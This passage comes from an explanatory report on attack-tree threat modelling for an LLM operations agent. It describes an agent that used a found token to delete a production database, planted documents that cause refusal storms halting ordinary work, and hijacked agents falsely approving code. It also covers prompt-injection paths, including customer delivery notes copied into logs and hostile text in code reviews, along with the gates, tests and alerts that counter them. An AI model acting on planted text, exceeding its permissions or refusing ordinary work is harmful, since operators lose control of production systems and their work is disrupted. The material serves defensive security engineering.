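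The researchers also set the complexity of the injection step by whether most of its preconditions are easy or hard, counting a tie as hard. In the example, four are easy and one is hard. If an analyst added three more hard preconditions, the tie would lower the path's score from 3.89 to 2.22, the same reduction the guardrails achieved, even though the attacker could still use any of the four easy ones. The shop shouldn't copy this rule, because extra options can't make an attack harder.

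A more serious problem for the shop is that the tree puts indirect injection behind the same five preconditions as direct injection, so better logins and safer computers appear to protect against both. An outsider who can write to a source that the assistant reads needs none of the five. The website visitor in the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues had no account to steal and still got false evidence to the agent. If the shop's team reused this tree, it might spend its budget on securing engineers' accounts and leave the customer tickets unprotected.

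Nagaraja and Bahsi report that many paths had overall CVSS scores around 7.5 out of 10, because the paths shared similar access conditions and each goal had one serious kind of impact. They consider the position of the weakness and how much the score changes after a defence is added more informative than the absolute score. The diagram is therefore useful for discussing controls but poor for ranking undefended risks.

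### Schneider's five zones

Schneider, whose tree for a stolen developer credential appeared earlier, looks for attack paths by going through five zones of an agent system: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. He first describes each attack as a story that crosses the zones, then turns only the most serious stories into trees. He labels each node with its zone, OWASP entry, and related requirements.

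Schneider also treats the agent as a possible adversary. It may act against its owner's wishes without outside influence, or someone may hijack it and turn it against its user. He thinks teams tend to forget the hijacked agent because it may appear to be doing its normal job. For each persona, he writes down a goal and the harm it would cause before drawing any nodes, which helps avoid a vague root such as "attacker compromises the agent".

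Schneider argues against relying on component checklists such as STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that reviewers check for in each part of a system. He describes an office assistant whose mailbox, document search, model and tools could each pass such a review. A hostile email could still travel through all of them and lead the assistant to disclose data, much as in EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the victim. The argument is plausible, but Schneider wrote the example review himself, so it doesn't show that an actual STRIDE review missed EchoLeak.

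The tree for the stolen credential is a better test, because Schneider compared its controls with the AIUC-1 standard. One control was to pin each tool's definition. In its May 2026 mapping, OWASP found no AIUC-1 requirement for this. By the July release, the standard included it as a supplemental item, which an auditor checks only if the organisation chooses to include it. A team that followed only the default requirements would therefore have missed a control in the tree.

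Another checklist would have revealed the gap, however. OWASP's mapping found it by comparing AIUC-1 with OWASP's prevention guidelines, which already recommended such controls. The tree added a reason for the control in this system.

Schneider's node for a malicious MCP server gives stronger support to trees, because comparing it with the mapping exposes a gap. The mapping links supply-chain risks to a requirement for checks on suppliers, but the requirement's text covers providers of AI models and does not require a company to check who wrote a small MCP server. A team could meet the requirement and mark the risk as covered without checking who wrote the code its agent runs.

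Schneider sells security assessments that use this method. He describes his experience with it but doesn't say how many reviews included a decision that a tree changed, or report results from teams that worked without one.

### Trees written by a language model

An analyst needs time and knowledge to build any of these trees, and a language model might supply some of both. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues at AWS tested a system that reads an application's source code and produces attack trees (*THREATFOREST*, 2026). The system divides the job among several agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent describes the application, another lists threats, and others build a tree for each threat and propose defences. Ordinary programs check that the output has the right structure, and people can correct it at three points.

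The system also links each step of a tree to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques. A separate, smaller model converts the step and every technique description into lists of numbers, and the system picks the technique whose numbers are most similar to the step's. This costs less than asking a large model about each step and gives the same answer every time.

Leo and colleagues ran the system on seven sample applications, including a healthcare analytics service and a chatbot. They compared its results with those the same model produced in a single call. Three LLM raters scored the results, and another LLM could confirm or lower their scores. On their scale, 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. The score for technique links is the share of links that the raters accepted.

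| Measure | Several agents | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Links to ATT&CK techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Proposed defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The system with several agents produced slightly better trees and far more steps, but the single call did better on everything else the raters scored. The extra steps may mean better coverage or just more for an engineer to read. The study didn't test whether they revealed weaknesses that the single call had missed.

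The worst errors were in the technique links. The raters accepted only 29% of them. In one tree for the chatbot, a step stated that an insider already had access to a database. The system linked it to a technique for running code in a cloud service, although the step described a precondition and no code ran. Requiring a closer match would remove some weak links but wouldn't correct the others. The single call let the large model name the technique itself, which more than doubled the share of acceptable links.

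The raters also found exaggerated claims and references to components that the application didn't appear to have. Leo and colleagues didn't measure how often the model invented threats. The automatic checks can detect a missing field or a broken link between nodes, but not a well-formed step that is wrong.

The system also listed 12 threats for the chatbot but produced only nine trees, so at least three threats had no tree of their own. It builds each tree separately, so the same compromised role can appear in several trees with no link between them. A person would have to find these shared leaves before using the trees in calculations.

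The system adds probabilities to the trees, but the shop shouldn't use them as leaf values. They depend partly on how closely each step resembles its ATT&CK technique, and matching steps to techniques was the least reliable part of the system. The system also gives every precondition a probability of 1. In the chatbot example, this assumes that a malicious insider with database access already exists, which may be the most uncertain part of the path.

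The quality scores also need some caution because language models graded a language model's work. The raters' scores agreed fairly well, and a judge from a different model family gave similar but higher scores on a sample. Different models can still miss the same flaws. Leo and colleagues planned for human experts to review the scores, but the published numbers don't depend on that review. The sample applications were also small enough for an expert to review in one session.

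The study therefore supports using a model to write a first draft that an expert then corrects. It doesn't show that a team using such a draft makes better decisions than a team using a checklist, because the researchers didn't track any team's decisions.

### Controlled comparisons with other methods

A case study can't show what the same people would have found without an attack tree. *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009) addressed this with two controlled experiments that compared attack trees with misuse cases, which are diagrams that show a system's normal uses together with what hostile users might do.

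The experiments had 28 and 35 participants, who each worked alone on two tasks, using attack trees for one and misuse cases for the other. The researchers varied the order of the techniques and tasks. They counted the threats each person found, compared the types of threat and asked participants what they thought of the techniques.

Participants found more threats with attack trees. The advantage was greater in the experiment where they started without a ready-made diagram of the system's normal uses. They had similar opinions of the two techniques, and a person's opinion of a technique did not correlate with how well they did with it.

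That last result limits what user surveys can show, since people can like a method without finding more threats with it. Schneider cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which users understood attack–defence trees and found them useful. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite work by Schiele and Gadyatskaya with similar conclusions about people with limited technical backgrounds. These studies are still good reasons to expect that the shop's engineers could read a tree.

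Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with another kind of diagram, so their experiments leave the question about checklists open. They also counted threats rather than decisions about controls. A long list of threats may not help a team that already knows about prompt injection and has to choose between a commit gate and better filters.

None of the case studies described here includes this comparison. Leo and colleagues came closest, but they compared two ways for a model to write attack trees and had no group that used a method other than trees. A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same checklist and the same agent design with known weaknesses, but give only one group an attack tree. Researchers could then count the weaknesses each group found and check whether its chosen controls would block them.

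## How a team builds, tests and maintains the tree

Few published sources explain how to build an attack tree. In *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025), Schiele and Gadyatskaya found little guidance beyond Schneier's advice to work down from the goal and a manual for an analyst working alone. Where these fall short, the shop's team can follow the practices of people who regularly model threats.

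GDS's *Threat Modelling*, a guide for digital teams in the UK government, divides the work into three sessions: finding threats, analysing them and choosing responses. Someone who knows the system explains it to developers and security staff. Product managers and user researchers often contribute a different view.

People without technical training can take part too. Schiele and Gadyatskaya gave the same tasks to 53 participants with a strong computer science background and 49 with a very limited one. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they used attack–defence trees or what they thought of them. The shop's customer-service manager may be the only person who knows what customers can write into a ticket, although this study of students doesn't show that she would spot a flaw in a cloud role.

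One engineer at the shop should draw the tree and the others should add to it, rather than the group trying to agree on its shape in a meeting. Shostack (2014), in the chapter *Attack Trees*, describes a team that collected a very large set of threats to elections. The team failed to sort them into a tree in a facilitated group session, and individuals did it instead.

### Listing what the agent can reach

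The engineer starts with four lists.

| List | Entries for the shop | Question for each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Production assets | Checkout service, orders database, release pipeline, policy store | What harm would an unauthorised change do? |
| Identities | The agent's role, the commit gate's credential, the MCP servers' credentials, engineers' emergency credentials | What can it change, and who can read it? |
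| Tools | Restart, configuration, infrastructure code, log search | What is the worst call that the tool accepts? |
| Text sources | Logs, tickets, runbooks, alerts, tool descriptions, saved memory | Who can write there? |

The list of identities has to include credentials that nobody meant to give the agent. Let $C_0$ be the credentials it holds at the start. The engineer repeatedly adds any credential that the agent could read or obtain with those it already has:

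$$C_{k+1} = C_k \cup \{c : \text{an agent holding } C_k \text{ can obtain } c\}.$$

The team stops searching when a round adds nothing new. In the first round at PocketOS, the team would have found the token in an unrelated file, and checking the token's permissions would have shown that the agent could delete the production database.

This list also helps with the objection that attack trees suit fixed steps better than an adaptive agent. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, argue that an agent's trust boundaries move because the model chooses which systems to touch while it is running. A tree that depended on predicting those choices would fail, but the set of reachable credentials is the same whichever route the model takes. A leaf should therefore describe a condition, such as "a credential within the agent's reach can delete the orders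 database", without specifying the route. The list still misses unknown software flaws and harmful values in permitted calls.

Credentials also turn up in places that a list of storage systems leaves out. MAESTRO is a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model to the outside services and people around it. Its *Worked Example* describes an imaginary company where three agents review code, set up cloud infrastructure and deploy software. For each asset, the example records where it originates, where the company stores it and how it travels. This shows that credentials from the secrets manager also sit in the running agents' memory, where a debug log or crash report could expose them.

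### Drawing the flows and choosing the roots

Next, the engineer draws how text and authority move through the system. For example, a customer types a delivery note into the order form. If the order fails, the checkout service copies the note into an error entry. The log search tool returns the entry, the model reads it and proposes a change, and the commit gate applies the change with its own credential. Each arrow on the diagram needs one label for who can write the content that travels along it and another for the authority it carries.

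Software can find some of the data flows that the diagram shows as arrows. Leath and Huang's scanner, which they are promoting, found 24 assets and 169 data flows in the code of an agent with five tools. A diagram with 169 arrows is too crowded to use in a meeting, so the engineer should draw only the flows that can end in a write to production.

The team then writes one root for each harmful change, such as "the orders database is gone", "the fraud check is off" or "unapproved software runs on the checkout servers". All three are unauthorised production changes, and the same six branches apply to each, but the team separates them because their controls differ. The shop might require two approvals for a deletion and none for a restart, so a branch that is an AND node under one root can be an OR node under another. Many leaves will appear under several roots, and the engineer should give each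 shared leaf a single identifier so that nobody counts it twice.

### Expanding until every leaf has a test

A leaf is specific enough when an engineer can write a test that either reaches it or fails to. "A delivery note leads the agent to propose a weaker firewall rule" meets this standard, while "context manipulation" is too broad to test. Splitting the delivery note leaf by the language of the note would add leaves to the tree without changing any control.

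There is no rule for deciding when the tree is complete. Shostack notes that nobody knows how many children a node should have, so an analyst can ask good questions about a safe and still never think of freezing the metal and hitting it with a hammer. The team will find some missing leaves through incident reports, a second reader and other threat-modelling methods. For the rest, the shop has to rely on controls that work without anyone predicting the attack. If only the commit gate's credential can write to production, an attacker who manipulates the agent in an unlisted way still has to get past the gate.

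A tree's size becomes a problem long before the tree is complete. For example, a single line about planted instructions covers 24 combinations of six text sources and four tools. Slides from GraMSec, a workshop on graphical security models, contrast the theorist's view that large, complete trees are good with the practical view that people can't understand them or use them to make decisions. Shostack limits each tree to one page. When a branch outgrows the page, it becomes its own tree, and a small overview shows how the pages fit together. The shop can keep one line for planted instructions on the page and list the 24 combinations in a separate table.

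He also advises marking a prevented attack instead of deleting it, so later readers can see that someone considered it. The mark can be the ID of the test that shows the attack failing. This is safer than a note saying "impossible", because rerunning the test can show whether a change to the system has made the attack work again.

Some leaves will be outside the shop's control, such as a flaw in the cloud provider's permission system. Shostack warns that such problems tend to accumulate in attack trees. The team can record the provider as the owner of these leaves and focus on limiting the damage, for instance by keeping backups with a different company.

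### Finding the AND nodes that really exist

Shostack recommends using OR trees by default. This is sensible for the shop because an AND node drawn by mistake makes the system look safer than it is. The engineer should draw every node as an OR node and change one to AND only after a test shows that the design forces an attacker to complete every step under it.

For the commit gate, Bilal and colleagues supply a definition that translates directly into tests. Let $a$ be the proposed action, $x$ the current state of the system and $E$ the evidence behind the proposal. The gate's output is

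$$g = \mathbf{1}\{\Pi(a)=1 \;\land\; I(x \oplus a)=1 \;\land\; \text{Integrity}(E)=1\},$$

where $\Pi$ is the policy, $I$ checks the safety conditions on the state after the change, and the last term checks where the evidence came from and whether it is consistent. The gate allows the action only if all three conditions hold. The shop's gate has a fourth condition, a valid approval.

The team then tests the gate with five prepared calls, without involving a model. One call satisfies all four conditions and should go through. Each of the others breaks exactly one condition and should fail. If the call that lacks only an approval succeeds, the gate doesn't enforce approval, and the AND node in the diagram doesn't match the system.

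The engineer also has to try every credential in the reachable set against a copy of production. If a credential can write directly, it belongs on a path in the tree that bypasses the gate. Railway's dashboard would have passed the five calls, but the older interface that the PocketOS agent used would have failed this check.

### Scoring and choosing controls

A rough score is enough to decide which leaves deserve more work. GDS rates the attacker's reward and the difficulty of the attack, each from 0 to 5, then subtracts difficulty from reward. A planted delivery note might get $4-1=3$ and the theft of the gate's own credential $5-4=1$, so the team would look at the note first.

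This score doesn't work for accidents, because a model that misreads a runbook gets no reward from the mistake. For those leaves, the team can instead rate the harm and estimate how often the agent does the task. It should estimate probability ranges only for the few leaves that could change a decision, since many leaves in the gated calculation could not.

GDS lists three responses to a threat: prevent it, monitor it, or acknowledge the risk without acting immediately. The tree helps the team choose by showing which leaves each control covers. Removing the agent's write access to the policy store covers several paths at once, whereas a better injection filter covers part of one branch. A team that acknowledges a risk should still name an owner for it. In the MAESTRO example, two critical threats are marked "Deferred — immediate remediation needed", which gives nobody a clear instruction.

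### A completed leaf record

Here is how the record for the delivery note might look. The shop's test results, its estimate of attempts and the dates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Leaf | A delivery note leads the agent to propose a harmful configuration change |
| Place in the tree | Context manipulation, under a false diagnosis |
| Threat source | Anyone who can place an order |
| Precondition | A failed order copies the note into an error entry, the agent reads the entry, and the agent can propose configuration changes |
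| Evidence and its kind | Direct tests on operations agents: the attack worked in 90% of 180 trials with older models (Pasquini and colleagues). The shop's own test: 4 harmful proposals in 200 attempts. Incident reports: no known case |
| Likelihood range | 0.01 to 0.64 a year for at least one harmful proposal, before the control |
| Control | Replace the note with a neutral label before the agent reads the log. Require the database's own counters as evidence for any change to a connection limit |
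| Test | 200 runs with planted notes and 200 with ordinary ones, in an isolated copy of the shop, after every change of model or log format |
| Alert | A proposed value or target appears in a customer's text and nowhere else in the agent's context |
| Owner | Lead engineer, checkout |
| Review date | 15 January 2027 |

The range comes from two uncertain numbers. Four successes in 200 attempts is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. The team guesses that outsiders will make between 2 and 20 serious attempts a year. If the attempts are independent, the lowest combination gives a yearly probability of about 0.01 and the highest gives

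$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Even a range this wide helps the team decide what to work on next. More test runs would narrow the success rate, but only the alert can give the team some idea of how many attempts reach the agent. If this leaf made up the whole context branch, moving it from one end of the range to the other would change the gated total only from 0.092 to 0.129, using the earlier invented values and an independent approver. With an approver who reads the same evidence as the agent, the total would go from 0.110 to 0.335. The team should therefore test its approvers before spending another week on the delivery note.

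The record also needs a second range for the attack's success rate, measured with the control in place. If none of 200 attempts works with the labels on, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. An attacker who studies the labels might succeed more often than attempts using the prepared notes.

### When the evidence disagrees

An attack that worked in 90% of trials has no known victim among the public cases described earlier. These findings may not conflict, because a success rate and a count of known incidents measure different things. The lack of known victims does not by itself show that the laboratory result is unrealistic or that victims are hiding incidents.

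Suppose that $N$ companies have the same weakness, each faces $a$ attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each success becomes public with probability $d$. The expected number of known incidents in a year is

$$N \times a \times p \times d.$$

A laboratory test measures only the success rate $p$, and only under the test's own conditions. If 1,000 companies each faced an average of 0.2 attempts a year, half the attempts succeeded and 1% of the successes became public, there would be 100 successful attacks a year and one expected public case. If the cases are independent, the chance of no public case in a given year is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, so such a year would be unremarkable.

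If a tenth of the successes became public, the team would expect ten public cases in a year, and a year without any would be strong evidence against its assumptions. The assumed number of attempts would then be the most likely error, since nobody has measured it. The team should lower that number first and keep the tested success rate, unless the laboratory's agent differed from the shop's in some important way.

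Bilal and colleagues sort the evidence in their survey into four kinds, which keeps a team from relying on a source for more than it can support.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the shop | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests of LLM components or agents on operations work | False log entries that mislead an operations agent | The leaf is possible, with a rough success rate for similar designs |
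| Tests of operations technology, with or without an LLM | A program that checks network changes before release | The control works as a mechanism |
| Results from other fields | Attacks on coding agents | The shop should run the same test on its own agent |
| Standards and official guidance | Advice to give each agent its own identity | The control is worth considering |

A network checker, for example, can justify putting a check inside the commit gate, even though it doesn't show that any LLM agent has worked successfully behind such a gate. The shop should add incident reports and its own tests to the four. It should usually take the success rate from its own tests, because they use its model, tools and logs. But if published attacks that adapt to a defence succeed, the shop should trust that result over a good result from a fixed set of attacks, even its own.

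The shop can respond to an incident that has no laboratory rate, such as the PocketOS deletion. It can check in an afternoon whether the same preconditions exist in its own systems, and revoke any token that can do what Crane's could.

### Turning leaves into tests and alerts

For the branches that work through text, the team can borrow tests from the matrix in which Bilal and colleagues match threats to controls.

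| Threat | Main controls | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Separation of instructions from data, lists of allowed tools, gates that the model can't bypass | Attack success rate, unsafe tool-call rate, bypass attempts blocked |
| Poisoned runbooks | Signed or reviewed documents, filters by owner and age | How often the agent switches to the attacker's answer, share of retrieved text with a known source |
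| Documents that provoke refusals | A limit on refusals, other sources to fall back on | Refusal-storm rate, time to the first useful action |
| False telemetry | Comparison of independent signals | Inconsistencies detected, wrong repairs proposed |
| Tool misuse | Narrow permissions, strict parameter types, staged changes, approvals | Forbidden calls, unsafe values, speed and completeness of rollback |
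| Data theft | Removal of secrets before the model reads the text | Secret-leak rate |

The protocol has four steps. The team defines the permitted tools and the policy, lists the places where an attacker can write, runs hostile and clean versions of the same tasks, and reports both how often the attacks succeeded and how well the agent did its work. Bilal and colleagues also ask the team to report the extra cost and delay under attack.

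No single measurement is enough. Suppose that in 200 hostile runs the agent makes ten unsafe calls and the gate blocks nine. The unsafe tool-call rate is 5% per run, the gate's blocking rate is 90%, and one harmful change goes through. With a new model, the agent makes only one unsafe call in another 200 runs, and the gate fails to block it. The unsafe tool-call rate falls to 0.5% and the blocking rate falls to zero, but one harmful change still goes through. A single attempt also shows very little about the gate. The team can test the gate properly, however well the model behaves, by sending prepared calls straight to it.

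A refusal storm is a run of false refusals that halts the work. An attacker can cause one by planting a document that makes the agent treat ordinary tasks as forbidden. The storm changes nothing in production, but it can bring the attacker closer to the root goal of the shop's tree, because engineers in the middle of an outage may switch off the filter or use an emergency credential that bypasses the gate. The team should record how often engineers do either.

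Refusals can also make a bad agent look safe, because one that never acts makes no unsafe calls. Bilal and colleagues illustrate a better score with 100 replayed incidents. Half of them contain enough evidence for a diagnosis, and half lack a necessary part. An agent that stops in 42 of the incomplete cases and 6 of the complete ones scores

$$\frac{42}{50} - \frac{6}{50} = 0.72.$$

An agent that always stops scores zero, and so does one that never stops.

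The matrix has no row for stolen credentials, malicious tool updates or edits to the rules, so the shop has to write those tests itself. It can try a revoked token and confirm that the cloud refuses it, or install a harmless but unapproved version of a tool and check whether the agent can still call it. Software may eventually draft such tests. *STAF* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to turn attack trees for cars into test code, though cloud agents would need their own version.

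Each test should have a matching alert if the logs contain enough information to trigger one. Bilal and colleagues say the logs should include at least the policy version, the source of each piece of evidence, every tool call with its parameters and output, the proposed and applied diffs, and the checks that allowed the change.

### What STRIDE and MAESTRO find that the tree misses

The six threats in STRIDE are spoofing, tampering, repudiation (an action that nobody can trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An engineer who checks the shop's log store for each threat will find the planted delivery note under tampering. The same check will show that customers' addresses reach the company that runs the model through the logs, that a flood of errors could hide a real fault, and that an intruder could erase the traces of a change. A tree that starts from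 unauthorised changes does not cover the disclosed addresses or the flood of errors, and it may leave out the erased traces because the erasure happens after the attacker has succeeded.

STRIDE can miss attack paths that cross several parts of a system, as Schneider warned, and its users also miss threats within a single part. Schiele and Gadyatskaya describe an experiment in which most of the threats students found with STRIDE were genuine, but the students overlooked many others.

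A recent case study suggests that AI systems make this worse. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modeling methods to a company's system for reading customers' emails and writing market reports. The method based on STRIDE missed prompt injection, while the other two found it in all four of the processes examined. None of the three found supply-chain weaknesses or the risk of giving the model too much authority. One of the three builds attack graphs, which resemble attack trees, so drawing attack paths doesn't guarantee that a team will think of the right ones. The study covered only one system, and the researchers themselves judged which threats matched which category. To cover some of the threats that STRIDE misses, *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks on AI agents.

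MAESTRO focuses more on paths. In one chain from the worked example, hostile text in a proposed code change makes the reviewing agent approve the change. The next agents accept that approval, and a person who sees "approved" and "healthy" on the screen lets the code into production.

Another chain shows a gap in the shop's tree. An agent invents a firewall rule, a reviewer approves the plan that contains it, and weeks later an outsider finds the open port. The event never reaches the root, because the shop's definition counts even a careless approval as authorisation. MAESTRO treats hurried approval as a threat in its own right, and its proposed controls include a limit of ten requests per reviewer per hour and a second review of 15% of approved deployments. Even if the shop keeps its definition, it should analyse this threat too, perhaps by drawing a separate tree for harmful changes that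 somebody approved.

MAESTRO's example lists 32 controls, five of which the imaginary company has fully implemented, but it doesn't show which combination would break each attack chain. Drawing the first chain as a tree helps with this. Signing the messages between agents would stop an outsider from forging an approval, but it wouldn't break this chain, because the genuine reviewing agent sends the false approval. Making the human reviewer read the diff might break it, because the agent's verdict can't change the diff.

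The six branches also reveal gaps in the example's list of eight threats. The list omits edits to the policy rules, even though several controls depend on those rules. It also omits the direct use of a stolen production credential, although the example's conclusion is that production credentials are the ultimate target.

| Method | Starting point | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
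| STRIDE | Each part of a data-flow diagram | Disclosure, lost records and outages | Paths through several parts, threats specific to agents |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system | Model errors and failures that spread between layers | Which set of controls is enough |
| Attack tree | One harmful change | Combinations of steps and the control that breaks them | Harm that doesn't lead to the root |

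Combining all three takes less work than it sounds, because they can use the same lists and diagram. Shostack suggests using STRIDE to check a finished tree, and his appendix, *Threat Trees* (2014), has 15 ready-made trees for STRIDE threats. They predate LLM agents, but a tree for tampering with stored data still applies to a log. GDS uses STRIDE to prompt ideas and doesn't worry about whether each threat is in the correct category. The shop has to be slightly more careful when it calculates, because a path that appears in two branches is counted twice.

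### What triggers a review

A correct attack tree can quickly become wrong when a developer changes the agent. Leath and Huang call this threat-model drift, and their examples are adding a tool, editing the system prompt, connecting a plugin and turning on a new form of memory. After each change, the team should recheck the particular leaves it affects.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
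| New tool or tool version | The tool's code and description, and any credential it brings within reach |
| New model or system prompt | Every success rate that the team measured with the old one |
| New permission | The set of reachable credentials and every AND node that depends on them |
| New data source | Who can write to it, and whether the approver relies on it too |
| Incident or flaw at another company | Whether the same precondition exists at the shop |

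Changing the model affects the most leaves. Hijack rates varied so much between models in Shah's experiments that an old measurement may be useless after an upgrade, even if nobody on the team considered the upgrade a security change.

Leath and Huang's scanner runs whenever a developer proposes a code change and reports only the threats that the change adds, so engineers don't see the same warnings every day. Because it checks only code, it misses an administrator widening the agent's role in the cloud console or the supplier replacing the model version under the same name. The shop can cover those cases with a nightly job that compares the current tools, model version, permissions and text sources with the list saved at the last review and opens a ticket for any difference.

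Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven people at the company what would make them adopt a threat-modelling method. Their answers included templates, a connection to the ticket system and clear ownership. The seven had read a report on the methods but hadn't used them, so these are first impressions. They are still another good reason to store each leaf record as a ticket with a named owner instead of in a diagram that only its author uses.

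Some changes won't set off any trigger, so the team also needs scheduled reviews. GDS recommends a review every two months, with 90 minutes usually being enough, and new modelling sessions every year or before a significant change to the architecture. UK Government guidance on secure design also recommends repeating the work when new threats appear. Between reviews, the team should return any leaf whose date has passed to the upper end of its likelihood range until somebody reruns its test.
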